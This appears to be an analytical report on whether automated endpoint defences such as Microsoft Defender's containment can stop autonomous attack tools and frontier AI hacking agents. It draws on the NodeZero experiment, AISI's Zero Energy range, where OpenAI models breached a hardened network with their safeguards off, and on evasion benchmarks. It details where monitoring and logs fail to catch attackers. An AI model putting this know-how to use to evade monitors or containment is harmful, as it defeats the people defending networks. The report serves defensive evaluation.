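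Other companies run less automated response than the default because of their licences, not because of a decision about risk. Plan 1 of Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, the cheaper tier, includes only certain response actions, which staff start by hand. Attack disruption requires one of the higher subscriptions listed in Microsoft's setup guide. Licensing also limited the tests by Prinos and Brush, who left out one blocking feature because they could not control it automatically without a more expensive licence. They left out another because their virtual machines lacked the necessary hardware.

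Old or incomplete installations have a similar effect. The setup guide specifies a minimum version of the endpoint agent for containing a user and a particular discovery setting for containing an unmanaged device. It also requires certain logs on the central servers. For the cloud applications, the customer must tick every box when connecting Microsoft 365, and Microsoft warns that missing one can leave the feature only partly working. A company can meet most of these requirements, see attack disruption in its console and still have a gap that nobody notices until an intrusion.

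Two test ranges with identical default settings can differ a great deal in how much the software can isolate if their mix of machines differs. Prinos and Brush's lab consists of three central servers, three other Windows servers, a Linux machine and a single workstation. Under the scope Microsoft described in August, only the workstation would qualify for automatic isolation. In an ordinary office, where laptops far outnumber servers, most machines would qualify.

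Some organisations run more automation than the default. An older customer can move from "Semi" to "Full". ASD, the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes a reference configuration that sets Windows 10 and 11 devices to full remediation. This recommendation to agencies gives administrators official backing for the setting, but doesn't show how many agencies follow it.

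Outside services can add isolation on top of the EDR product. Alert Logic's *Configure Simple Response for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* explains how customers can have the monitoring company isolate a machine automatically after an incident, and exempt chosen machines if they wish. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* offers a ready-made playbook that isolates a machine after a high-severity infection, either immediately or once an administrator approves. Neither arrangement would show in Defender's own settings, so an intruder could lose access to a machine even if Defender's automation level was low.

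### How many let software isolate machines unattended?

Default settings are weak evidence of what customers run, and Microsoft's documentation does not give the number or share of customers on each automation level. The closest figure comes from a year of data in which, according to Microsoft, customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels. Microsoft collected the data itself and sells the product.

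The comparison shows that some customers run lower levels of automation. It is weaker evidence that full automation caused the difference, because companies that choose full automation may also have more machines, have more malware to remove, or keep the rest of their security in better order. The comparison also concerns malicious files, whereas what matters for a test of AI attack agents is whether the software is allowed to cut off a machine.

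A useful survey would have to ask about automatic isolation separately. Defender could not isolate workstations by itself until May 2026, so a survey from 2025 could have counted only companies that used custom playbooks or other vendors' products. A useful survey would also have to ask which machines are covered, because the imaginary firm could automatically isolate 300 laptops but not the file server that the intruder is after.

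Prinos and Brush kept Microsoft's automatic response at its default of "Full" during their tests. They argue that turning it off would have made their own defending agents easier to study, but that the result might no longer resemble what enterprises run. The argument is sound for companies that joined after August 2020 and never changed the setting. For older or more cautious customers it is an assumption, and Microsoft's 40% comparison shows that it is wrong for some customers.

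### Product tests have the same problem

This question has come up for years in independent tests of security products, and the best-known tests handle it differently. The research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruder techniques. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, testers imitate known intruder groups against commercial EDR products, and the results include scores for detection and protection. Prinos and Brush report that vendors can change their products' policies to improve those scores, and that the public results do not disclose the specific changes.

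A buyer who reads a high score therefore can't tell whether it came from settings that a company could tolerate. An aggressive blocking rule inconveniences nobody in a lab with no ordinary staff. Prinos and Brush's own range also had no users, so where a rule offered a "warn" setting, which lets a user click past the block, they had to treat it as a full block.

Contributors to the EDR Telemetry Project, an open-source effort to compare what products record, carry out controlled actions against products in their default configuration and publish the raw telemetry. Other people can reproduce these tests because they can start from the same settings. But Prinos and Brush point out that the project doesn't measure what happens when a customer tunes the policies, so it probably underrates a product whose owner has spent a year doing so.

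Defender for Endpoint has more than 100 baseline settings, too many to test every combination. Even if each could only be on or off, 100 settings would allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testers therefore have to choose a few configurations and report which ones they used. Prinos and Brush described theirs in some detail. They also turned off Defender's cloud-based detection, because Microsoft changes it independently and they wanted to keep the defence constant. The experiment was better controlled as a result, but the defender was less like one a customer would run, since the attack surface reduction (ASR) rule that judges a program by its reputation relies on Microsoft's cloud.

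Older results need the same care. In 2021 Karantzas and Patsakis tested eleven commercial EDR products against four scenarios modelled on advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. According to Prinos and Brush's summary, most of the products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. Karantzas and Patsakis also noted that little research had measured false alarms and response times in realistic conditions.

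In 2024, Shen and colleagues analysed MITRE's published results for 37 vendors. Their study is the source for the earlier point that an alert on a single step is too uncertain for a product to act on. Another 2024 study, by Virkud and colleagues, found that the detection rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic covered about 48% to 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK. Even when its rules covered a technique, a product could miss a real attack that used it.

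Vendors have since changed how their products handle weak alerts. Microsoft's attack disruption combines alerts from several systems before it acts, which is close to the remedy Shen and colleagues called for. The 2021 finding is therefore weak evidence about current products. It still has some value because Prinos and Brush reached a broadly similar result in 2026, though Defender's records can understate how often it blocked something.

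The settings used in older tests can be just as hard to determine. In early 2021, a lab with a new Microsoft account would have started on "Full", while a lab with an account from 2019 could still have been on "Semi". Both could truthfully have reported testing Defender with its default settings.

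## What happened when Microsoft Defender faced an autonomous attacker?

Over nine days in May 2026, Prinos and Brush ran an automated attack tool against Microsoft Defender XDR 20 times, with Defender's automation level at its default of "Full". In some early runs, Defender stopped the tool so quickly that the researchers got almost no data. In the runs they analysed, Defender logged thousands of blocks, nearly all of them because Defender had contained one user account. But Prinos and Brush do not report how much of the network the tool took over, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Defender held the attacker off.

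### A test built to compare defenders

The experiment compared two AI agents that choose Defender's settings, and the attacker served mainly to measure how well they did. The network was an eight-machine version of Game of Active Directory, a deliberately vulnerable practice lab from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and machines on a company network, and it runs on the central servers that check passwords. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), which tested language models as attackers on the same lab, describes it as having several attack routes and insecure settings. Prinos and Brush split their version into two separately administered parts, so the attacker could not reach every machine from the first one it took over.

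The attacker was NodeZero, a tool sold by the researchers' employer, Horizon3.ai. It chains attack steps together without a person directing it. According to the company's press release, *Horizon3.ai’s NodeZero®, the World’s Most Experienced AI Hacker, Drives 102% ARR Growth*, more than 5,200 organisations rely on it.

It is doubtful whether NodeZero counts as an AI attack agent. Prinos and Brush leave open whether their findings would carry over to attackers based on large language models. Such an attacker might choose other routes, or react differently when it loses an account. The experiment is therefore direct evidence of how Defender performs against an autonomous attack tool, but only indirect evidence of how it would perform against a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

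Each trial began with a baseline attack on the lab with no added rules. An AI defending agent then read the records of the attack and chose which settings to change, with a budget for two or three upgrades a round. The researchers' software applied the changes, waited for the machines to restart and launched NodeZero again. One defending agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco. Prinos and Brush ran four pairs of trials. The two agents in each pair shared a baseline, so there were 4 baseline runs and 16 later ones.

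The agents changed few settings. In six of the eight trials they settled on the same three: an attack surface reduction (ASR) rule against password theft, another against remote commands, and a Windows protection for stored login secrets. NodeZero therefore never faced more than two of the 19 ASR rules in the catalogue. Firewall and application-control rules blocked nothing in any of the 16 later runs.

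The lab's starting defenses were also slightly weaker than a new Microsoft customer's. The researchers' reset removed even the one ASR rule that blocks by default, and the agents had to use half a round's budget to switch it on. Cloud-delivered protection was off throughout. Neither choice seems to have disabled containment, which fired in all four pairs. According to Microsoft, attack disruption can act on a machine whether its antivirus is in active, passive or EDR block mode.

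### Why the early runs came back nearly empty

Every run left open alerts and incidents in Defender. As these piled up, Defender rated the lab's machines high risk. At the next attack, it contained user accounts and isolated machines. It also stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal passwords and move between machines before those attempts could produce any telemetry. Several consecutive runs returned almost no data.

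These are the only runs in which Defender clearly stopped the attacker, and Prinos and Brush treated them as spoiled. That was right for their purpose, because two defending agents can't be compared if the attacker stops at once whichever agent chose the settings. But the runs do show that automatic response at the default level can stop NodeZero on this network, at least once the risk ratings are high enough.

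The runs are weak evidence about how Defender handles a new intrusion, because the imaginary firm would not have that backlog of alerts during a first break-in. They are closer to a second attack on a company still dealing with the first, when many open alerts from the week before would be normal.

To fix this, the researchers had their software close old alerts and incidents, release isolated machines and reset the risk ratings. Microsoft offered no way to release contained user accounts by program, so a person had to do it by hand in the Defender portal. If somebody missed one, the next run would have started with that account already contained. The software also checked for old alerts and high risk ratings before each experiment, but it only warned about them and let the run go ahead.

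Prinos and Brush began fully cleaning up the lab between runs only after Pair 2. Pairs 1 and 2 account for 12 of the 20 runs, so most of the data comes from a lab that may still have contained traces of earlier attacks.

### Which part of Defender did the blocking?

To measure the defending agents' contribution, the researchers separated blocks made by ASR rules, which the agents had switched on, from blocks that resulted from Defender containing a user. They label the containment blocks "AIR", although Microsoft attributes containment to automatic attack disruption. The table totals their counts for the 16 runs after the baselines.

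| Pair | Runs after the baseline | Rule blocks | Containment blocks | Rules' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 26 | 1,401 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 2,325 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 19 | 36.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 962 | 0.6% |

The rules accounted for 1.8% of all blocks when Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the settings and 0.7% when Foundation-Sec-8B chose them, and containment accounted for the rest. Pair 3 looks different only because containment almost disappeared there, for reasons unrelated to the rules.

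The two columns of blocks count different things, however. A containment block is one attempt that a protected machine refused. If a contained account tries to open a shared file on that machine and tries again a second later, Defender logs two blocks. Microsoft shows the number of contained accounts separately on the incident page, where contained users and machines carry a label.

Defender's searchable log records ASR rule events much more sparingly. Microsoft's *Monitor attack surface reduction (ASR) rule activity* explains that the log shows only unique processes seen each hour, with the time of the first event in that hour. If a rule blocks the same process 40 times between 14:00 and 15:00, starting at 14:02, the log will hold one record, stamped 14:02. The rule blocks in the table could therefore represent many more actual blocks.

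The rules probably could not have accounted for enough blocks to change the ranking. Across the campaign, NodeZero took 370 actions aimed at stealing passwords and 66 aimed at running remote commands, the two behaviours the rules target. Even if the rules had blocked each of these 436 actions once, those blocks would have made up only about 8% of the total.

But the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much each defence mattered. Since Defender contained essentially one account, the 4,707 containment blocks may come from no more than 16 decisions, one for each run. Blocking a single password theft could protect a company more than blocking 500 attempts to open the same shared folder. Prinos and Brush also point out that the two defences cover different parts of an attack. The rules stop single actions on a machine, while containment interferes with movement between machines and the collection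 of files, so a company that dropped its rules could not rely on containment to replace them.

The rules' share was also small largely because 17 of the 19 were never on. A company that had spent a year moving its rules to block mode would probably see a different split. Horizon3.ai promotes automatic tuning of Defender's settings, so it had no commercial reason to want a result in which tuned rules made about 1% of the blocks. That makes the finding a little more credible than most vendor research.

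### From 111 blocks to 991 in two days

A baseline run on 18 May produced 111 containment blocks. Another on 20 May, with the same lab and Defender settings, produced 991. New types of containment record also appeared in the log during the campaign, covering remote desktop sessions and another form of remote access. Prinos and Brush conclude that Defender's automatic behaviour changed while they were testing it.

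That may well be true, since Microsoft was adding to the feature at the time and dates automatic isolation of workstations to the same month. A cloud-connected product can change overnight without anyone in the lab changing a setting.

The old alerts may also be a cause, since both baselines predate the full clean-up. Judging by the counts, the 18 May baseline belongs to Pair 2 and the 20 May baseline to Pair 1, despite the numbering. If the other five runs of Pair 2 came straight after their baseline, NodeZero had attacked the same eight machines up to five more times before the count reached 991.

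NodeZero could also account for part of the jump. The researchers acknowledge that its route, reuse of credentials and timing vary from run to run. Every refused attempt adds a record, so an attacker that tries the same shared folder several hundred times will inflate the count without Defender doing anything new.

In one trial in Pair 4, Foundation-Sec-8B's only choice was to leave off a protection that was already off. The next run in effect repeated the baseline, with the full clean-up in place, but containment blocks still rose from 71 to 924. Leftover alerts should not have caused the rise, but a contained account that nobody had released by hand could have, as could a change at Microsoft or in NodeZero's behaviour. In the other trial from the same baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on both rules and the login protection, and the last run ended with 34 containment blocks.

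In Pair 1, containment blocks fell from 991 to 305 after Claude Sonnet 4.6 had chosen the settings, but in Pair 2 they rose from 111 to 387. With swings this large, a single before-and-after comparison is nearly worthless. A researcher who had run only one of these pairs could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the rules affect containment.

### One contained account

When Defender contained an account after the baseline, it was essentially always the one NodeZero had used for its first foothold. NodeZero went on to use many others, including those of administrators and ordinary users and the machines' own accounts, and Defender contained none of them.

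By contrast, in the older encryption case that Microsoft describes, Defender also contained the intruders' later accounts. Microsoft picked that case to illustrate the feature, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The encryption attempts probably also gave Defender strong evidence against each new account. A penetration test is not meant to do damage, so it may never produce such evidence.

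Prinos and Brush do not explain the pattern. They gave NodeZero the same starting credentials in every run and warn that a different first account might have led to different results. An account that stayed contained from one run to the next would also produce this pattern, because the same account would appear as contained each time.

The researchers say this finding is based on 19 "post-baseline" attacks, but their tables contain 16. There were 20 runs in all, so the 19 may be every run after the first. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding.

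### What "detected" and "prevented" mean here

The researchers also compared each trial's baseline with its last run, reporting the share of events that Defender detected and the share it prevented. The table shows these shares as baseline → last run.

| Pair | Defending agent | Detected | Prevented | Containment blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% → 100% | 2.6% → 0.8% | 991 → 305 |
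| 1 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 98.9% → 86.1% | 2.6% → 15.4% | 991 → 303 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 89.7% | 0% → 10.3% | 111 → 387 |
| 2 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 111 → 86 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% → 97.7% | 2.9% → 2.3% | 2 → 2 |
| 3 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 96.0% → 95.9% | 2.9% → 2.9% | 2 → 12 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% → 97.8% | 3.2% → 2.2% | 71 → 34 |
| 4 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 95.7% → 99.2% | 3.2% → 3.8% | 71 → 924 |

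Defender detected at least 86% of events and prevented at most 15.4%, but these percentages don't measure the share of the attacker's actions that it detected or stopped. Each event is a row in a table that the researchers built by matching NodeZero's log with Defender's by machine and time. NodeZero logged about 2,388 actions in the whole campaign, or roughly 119 a run, but the matched table for a single run has between 560 and 4,260 rows.

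Most rows must therefore come from Defender's records or repeat the same attacker action many times. If a table consists largely of Defender's records, nearly every row will contain a detection. The 98.9% in Pair 1 therefore does not measure how likely Defender is to detect an attacker's next action.

The prevention figures, by contrast, understate how often Defender hindered NodeZero, because they evidently leave out most of what containment did. In the Pair 1 baseline, 2.6% of 1,790 rows were counted as prevented, or about 47 events, yet Defender logged 991 containment blocks in that run. In the Pair 2 baseline, the prevented share was zero, though Defender logged 111 containment blocks.

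The two percentages may not be independent either. In several cases they add up to 100, as with 89.7% and 10.3% in Pair 2. That would happen if events that Defender prevented were not also counted as detected. The drop from 100% to 89.7% would then mean that Defender blocked more events, not that it missed any.

Even so, Defender produced about 207,000 alerts over the campaign for an analyst to investigate, or about 87 for each action NodeZero took.

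### Late records and missing ones

Prinos and Brush also tried to match individual rule blocks to individual attacker actions. Neither rule logged a block within 60 seconds of a matching action by NodeZero, and the typical gap was between 8 and 24 minutes. Taken at face value, these results mean that both rules failed completely.

The log's hourly limit offers a more innocent explanation. In the example with the 40 blocks, an attack that the rule stopped at 14:50 would have no record of its own, and the nearest record would be 48 minutes away. A researcher who searched the log for entries within a minute of the attack would find nothing and might conclude that the rule had missed it.

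The researchers therefore looked at which programs had triggered each rule. There were 66 attempts to run remote commands, and the rule against them fired 47 times, mostly on processes that NodeZero had started. The log shows at most one event per process per hour, so the rule may have stopped more than 47 attempts.

The rule against password theft did worse. It fired 55 times, while NodeZero made 370 attempts. The ratio is 15%, but that is not the share of attempts the rule caught. At least 42 of the 55 events came from ordinary Windows services or the software that runs machines in Microsoft's cloud.

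Prinos and Brush describe the other 13 inconsistently. In one passage, they attribute 69% of the events to a standard Windows service process, 7% to cloud software and the rest to other system programs, including command-line programs that an attacker could also use. In another, the shares are 89% and 11%, and they call all of the activity benign. The records therefore contain little evidence that this rule ever stopped NodeZero from stealing a password, but the hourly limit means they can't exclude the possibility.

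The totals also don't match. The two rules fired 102 times, exactly twice the 51 rule blocks counted after the baselines. Some firings may have only been logged, since two trials used log-only mode part of the time, but then the exact doubling would be a coincidence.

NodeZero's log provides a check on Defender's. On 15 occasions, NodeZero delivered a program to a machine and something prevented it from running. In 13 of these cases, Defender's log contained a named block on the same machine within five minutes. In the other two it did not, which Prinos and Brush report as 13% of interventions missing from Defender's telemetry. With only 15 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The check also covers only one way in which Defender can intervene.

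Defender's log can merge a block with others from the same hour or leave it out. Prinos and Brush explain that the log is meant for analysts investigating an intrusion, who want to know that a rule is firing on a machine. These analysts would gain little from 40 identical lines, but a researcher measuring how often the rule worked needs all of them.

### How far did NodeZero get?

None of these counts measures whether the attack succeeded. The researchers had the data to report this, because NodeZero's log marks each action as a success, a failure or unknown, and their own software estimated how many machines and passwords each step had exposed. But they published neither the number of machines taken over nor how often NodeZero gained control of one of the central servers. They were studying the defending agents, and they present even their comparison of those agents as a sample benchmark.

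Some evidence suggests that NodeZero often got well past its first machine. It used administrators' accounts, although it may not have stolen all the credentials, because the researchers supplied some in advance. The matched tables for the baseline runs also roughly doubled once the full clean-up began, from an average of about 1,630 rows to about 3,310. An attacker that Defender interrupts less will do more and leave more to record, but the size of the tables also depends on how much Defender logs, which was changing during the same nine days.

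## What happened when endpoint protection was the only defender in a government test?

Prinos and Brush reported thousands of blocks by Defender but not how far the attacker got. By contrast, news coverage of Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, gives a clear result for the attackers but only a few words about the software that defended the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models in its title reached the goal in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

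### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyber security, reviewed the security architecture. Its reviewers found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Spanish-language report that takes this detail from another outlet.

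The network has three Active Directory forests, which Help Net Security lists as corporate, management and R&D. A forest is a self-contained set of accounts and machines with its own central servers, so an administrator of one does not automatically control the others. If the imaginary firm worked this way, an intruder with the IT administrator's password could take over the office file server without gaining access to the research machines.

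Some of the other controls remove things that intruders usually rely on. Administrators work from a dedicated workstation, so their passwords should not be on an ordinary laptop, as one was at the imaginary firm. Machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it harder to forge or read. Staff use single sign-on, where one login opens several applications. Endpoint protection is used in addition to these controls.

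Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack route planted by its builders, so nobody could be sure in advance that the range had a solution. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible. The successes showed that a route existed, so the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, can't be explained by an impossible task.

Each model began on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. It could reach the network but had no account on it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To pass, it had to submit the hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, for the built-in administrator account there. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, reports that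 AISI gave the models this objective without hints.

### Twenty-three completed runs, twenty-three successes

The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the median times come from Help Net Security.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
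| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Excluding it is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would only lower the success rate to 92%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took nearly three times as long. Several headlines gave the fastest time, rounded to five hours.

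Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes make a rate that low less plausible, if the two models are as similar as their names suggest.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is harder to interpret because the news reports give neither the number of attempts nor the token limit. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days, so if AISI stopped GPT-5.6 Sol much sooner, the model may have run out of tokens while it still had approaches to try.

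AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI. Half of the 12 runs took about 15.4 hours or more and the rest took at least 5.3 hours, for a total of at least 124 hours. Four days contain only 96 hours, so some runs must have overlapped, presumably on separate copies of the range. If AISI started each run from a fresh copy, it also avoided the leftover alerts that spoiled Prinos and Brush's early runs.

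AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the defences "the first time we tested", as quoted in Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The range therefore became much less useful for ranking models almost immediately. Completion rates distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from its two successors, but only time and cost distinguish the successors from each other. GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra and cost 2.6 times as much.

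Both successful models did original research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. Anews reports that AISI's researchers saw the results as supporting OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating of both models. The rating applies to models that can develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets by themselves.

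### What was the endpoint protection?

According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy's only active defence was automated endpoint protection, with no people or AI responding to incidents. The news reports don't name the product or describe its settings, and they don't mention whether it could isolate a machine or lock an account, or how many times it blocked something.

"Endpoint protection" can mean either software that only blocks single actions or a product, such as CrowdStrike's, that can isolate whole machines, so the term alone doesn't establish whether the defender in this test could isolate a machine.

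If the software could only block single actions, a blocked model kept its access. With 15 hours and nobody watching, it could study what had failed and try something else. In that case, the 23 successes would show that prevention on a hardened network did not stop these models when they had time to keep trying. They would not be evidence about containment, because the software would not have contained any of the models.

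If the endpoint protection software could isolate machines and lock accounts, the models' successes would be more impressive. Either the software never had enough evidence to act, or it acted and the models reached the goal anyway. These are very different achievements, and only the software's log could show which one occurred.

The test conditions point weakly towards the first possibility. AISI ran every evaluation with the internet off, and the company's systems ran on its own machines with no cloud services. AISI contrasted this with most organisations, which rely on cloud-based security tools. Microsoft's attack disruption draws partly on cloud records, so it probably could not have worked normally in such a network. However, some endpoint products take their instructions from a server inside the customer's network, so an offline range could still have had automatic isolation.

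The models started from a Kali Linux machine set up for the attacker, which probably did not run the defender's software, so even a product that could isolate machines may have been unable to isolate that one. The protected machines would have had to block its traffic instead, which simpler products may not support.

The range had no security staff to see the alerts during a run. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the test, so AISI should have a record of what they did. Comparing that record with the endpoint product's log would show how much of the attack the product detected. Prinos and Brush attempted this comparison with NodeZero and Defender.

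The number of alerts matters because the runs were long enough for a night shift to respond. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra began a median run against the imaginary firm at 18:50 on Friday. It would finish at 10:14 on Saturday, and GPT-6 Astra would finish at 13:26 on Sunday. Analysts who work only office hours would not find out about either run until Monday. The GPT-6.2 Astra run would last more than 15 hours, so a clear alert in the first hour would give a night shift ample time to pull a machine off the network. If the software raised no alerts, the night shift might have nothing to respond to.

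### Which conditions helped the models?

AISI's caveats mostly describe conditions that made the task easier, but a few made it harder. The table sorts them by their likely effect.

| Condition | Likely effect on the models | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Easier | Public versions have safeguards against assisting attacks |
| No SOC or incident response | Easier | An alert led to nothing beyond what the software did itself |
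| Router misconfigured | Easier | The models could reach internal systems from the start |
| Virtualisation-based security off | Easier | Windows lacked a protection for login secrets |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Easier | Later security fixes were missing |
| Narrow goal | Easier | The models did not have to copy data or cause damage |
| Small network without cloud services | Uncertain | Less to search, but also fewer possible ways in |
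| No users or old, neglected systems | Probably harder | Nobody to deceive and no forgotten machine to exploit |
| No human help | Harder | An expert could have steered a model away from dead ends |

The router error had the most direct effect on where the models started. AISI had meant them to break into the network's outward-facing machines first, but the error, which AISI's own review of the range had missed, made that stage unnecessary. AISI, quoted by Mathur, said the models started from "a position of assumed compromise", as though an earlier intruder had already got them inside.

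Testers often choose such a starting point on purpose, and it isn't unusually generous. The intruder at the imaginary firm started with a working laptop and a logged-in employee, whereas the models had no login credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably started from the same place and still failed. The bigger problem is that the test provides less evidence about the defence, because the models bypassed the outward-facing machines, where endpoint protection might first have blocked them. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test from both outside and inside.

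Virtualisation-based security keeps sensitive parts of Windows in a separate protected area. One of its features, Credential Guard, protects login secrets this way, which intruders often use to move to other machines. AISI turned it off because it worked poorly with nested virtualisation (virtual machines running inside other virtual machines). Prinos and Brush left a protection out of their lab for a similar reason. A company with ordinary modern laptops would not have this problem, so ranges built from virtual machines can be easier to attack than the offices they represent. The 23 runs can't show how many of them would have failed with Credential Guard on.

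The age of the patches is a smaller concern. By the time AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the systems had missed at least ten weeks of updates, which is realistic for a company that is slow to update but not for one that patches within days. It is also unclear how much the missing updates helped, since AISI credits the models with devising new techniques, and an update can fix only weaknesses the software's maker knows about.

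The narrow goal is probably not a serious limit for the break-in itself, because the administrator account controls nearly everything in the research domain. But a real intruder would then copy the research data or encrypt the machines, and in Microsoft's older encryption case, those were the steps Defender blocked. Zero Energy ended before a containment product could have stepped in at that stage.

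An empty network could also have helped the defence, because unusual activity stands out when no staff are at work. AISI could have used stricter settings than most companies would tolerate, but it could equally have used ordinary settings that suited the models better.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, because a larger budget, a person guiding the agent, or better scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) could improve the results. That is reasonable for the conditions of the test, but the models might succeed less often against a real company, where the router may be secure, Credential Guard may be on and somebody may be reading the alerts.

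### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), alongside AISI's results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the results showed a real shift in what AI attackers can do. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says they are not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

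The second limit comes from the test's design. A range without a security team can't show whether a model could evade one, no matter how good its endpoint protection is.

Haigh was less reassuring about ordinary companies, noting that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. According to Diario TI, he said the newest models could, or probably can, breach some British organisations by themselves. He added that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

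The public results don't fully support the prediction that attacks would be detectable. Readers can't check the prediction without a count of alerts from Zero Energy, although the NCSC may have seen more than AISI published. AISI is more cautious, saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any detection or security team. An agent that outpaces a team doesn't need stealth if it finishes before anyone acts on the alerts.

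In line with this concern, the NCSC advises organisations to monitor continuously, respond rapidly to suspicious activity, and be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. Haigh also recommends fixing weaknesses within hours, protecting administrators' accounts, and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. According to Engadget, the NCSC considers any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier out of date. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of these measures is new.

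Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to gain this capability during 2027. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months. Adding that delay to GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 release gives March to July 2027, which agrees with his estimate. But AISI warned in July that its comparison was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, the disabled safeguards will be a much weaker caveat, because people who run a model on their own computers can often remove its safeguards.

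## What do other tests of AI agents against automated defences show?

Neither Prinos and Brush's experiment nor the news coverage of Zero Energy shows both what the defending software did and how far the attacker got. Other tests provide some of this kind of evidence. Their defenders range from monitoring tools that only raise alerts to AI agents that defend a network during an attack.

### Two monitoring systems on one cloud

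AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that tested AI models against a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Engineers use a staging copy to try out changes before release, so the models could not harm real data. The copy had the same detection systems as the live platform.

AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. It gave an autonomous agent that access and had it try to reach information that researchers should not be able to read. Several models found serious flaws that AISI had not known about and has since fixed. Using less than £150 of tokens, one model linked five steps into a route to other users' data.

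Two detection systems were running during the exercise. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which had a small sensor on each machine and scanned the whole cloud environment, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI reports no blocking or containment by either system.

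Automated response connected to the first system would have done nothing, because a playbook can't start without an alert. The second system could have triggered a response, but an anomaly is weaker evidence than a malicious verdict, and many companies would send it to an analyst's queue.

AISI does not say whether the flagged behaviour included the five-step route or only failed attempts around it. This may not matter much for containment, because isolation applies to a whole machine. If an alert about one failed attempt comes early enough, it can also stop the agent's undetected work from the same machine.

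This was a single exercise, and AISI ran it to find flaws in its platform, not to compare monitoring products. On a busy live system, the second product might have flagged less of the activity, or flagged it among hundreds of other unusual events.

### Evasion scores that stay near one half

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, measures evasion more systematically. Its evasion tasks test whether a model can avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Two other groups of tasks cover network attacks and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the tests OpenAI describes, a model had up to 1,000 turns per task and succeeded if it retrieved a hidden string of text.

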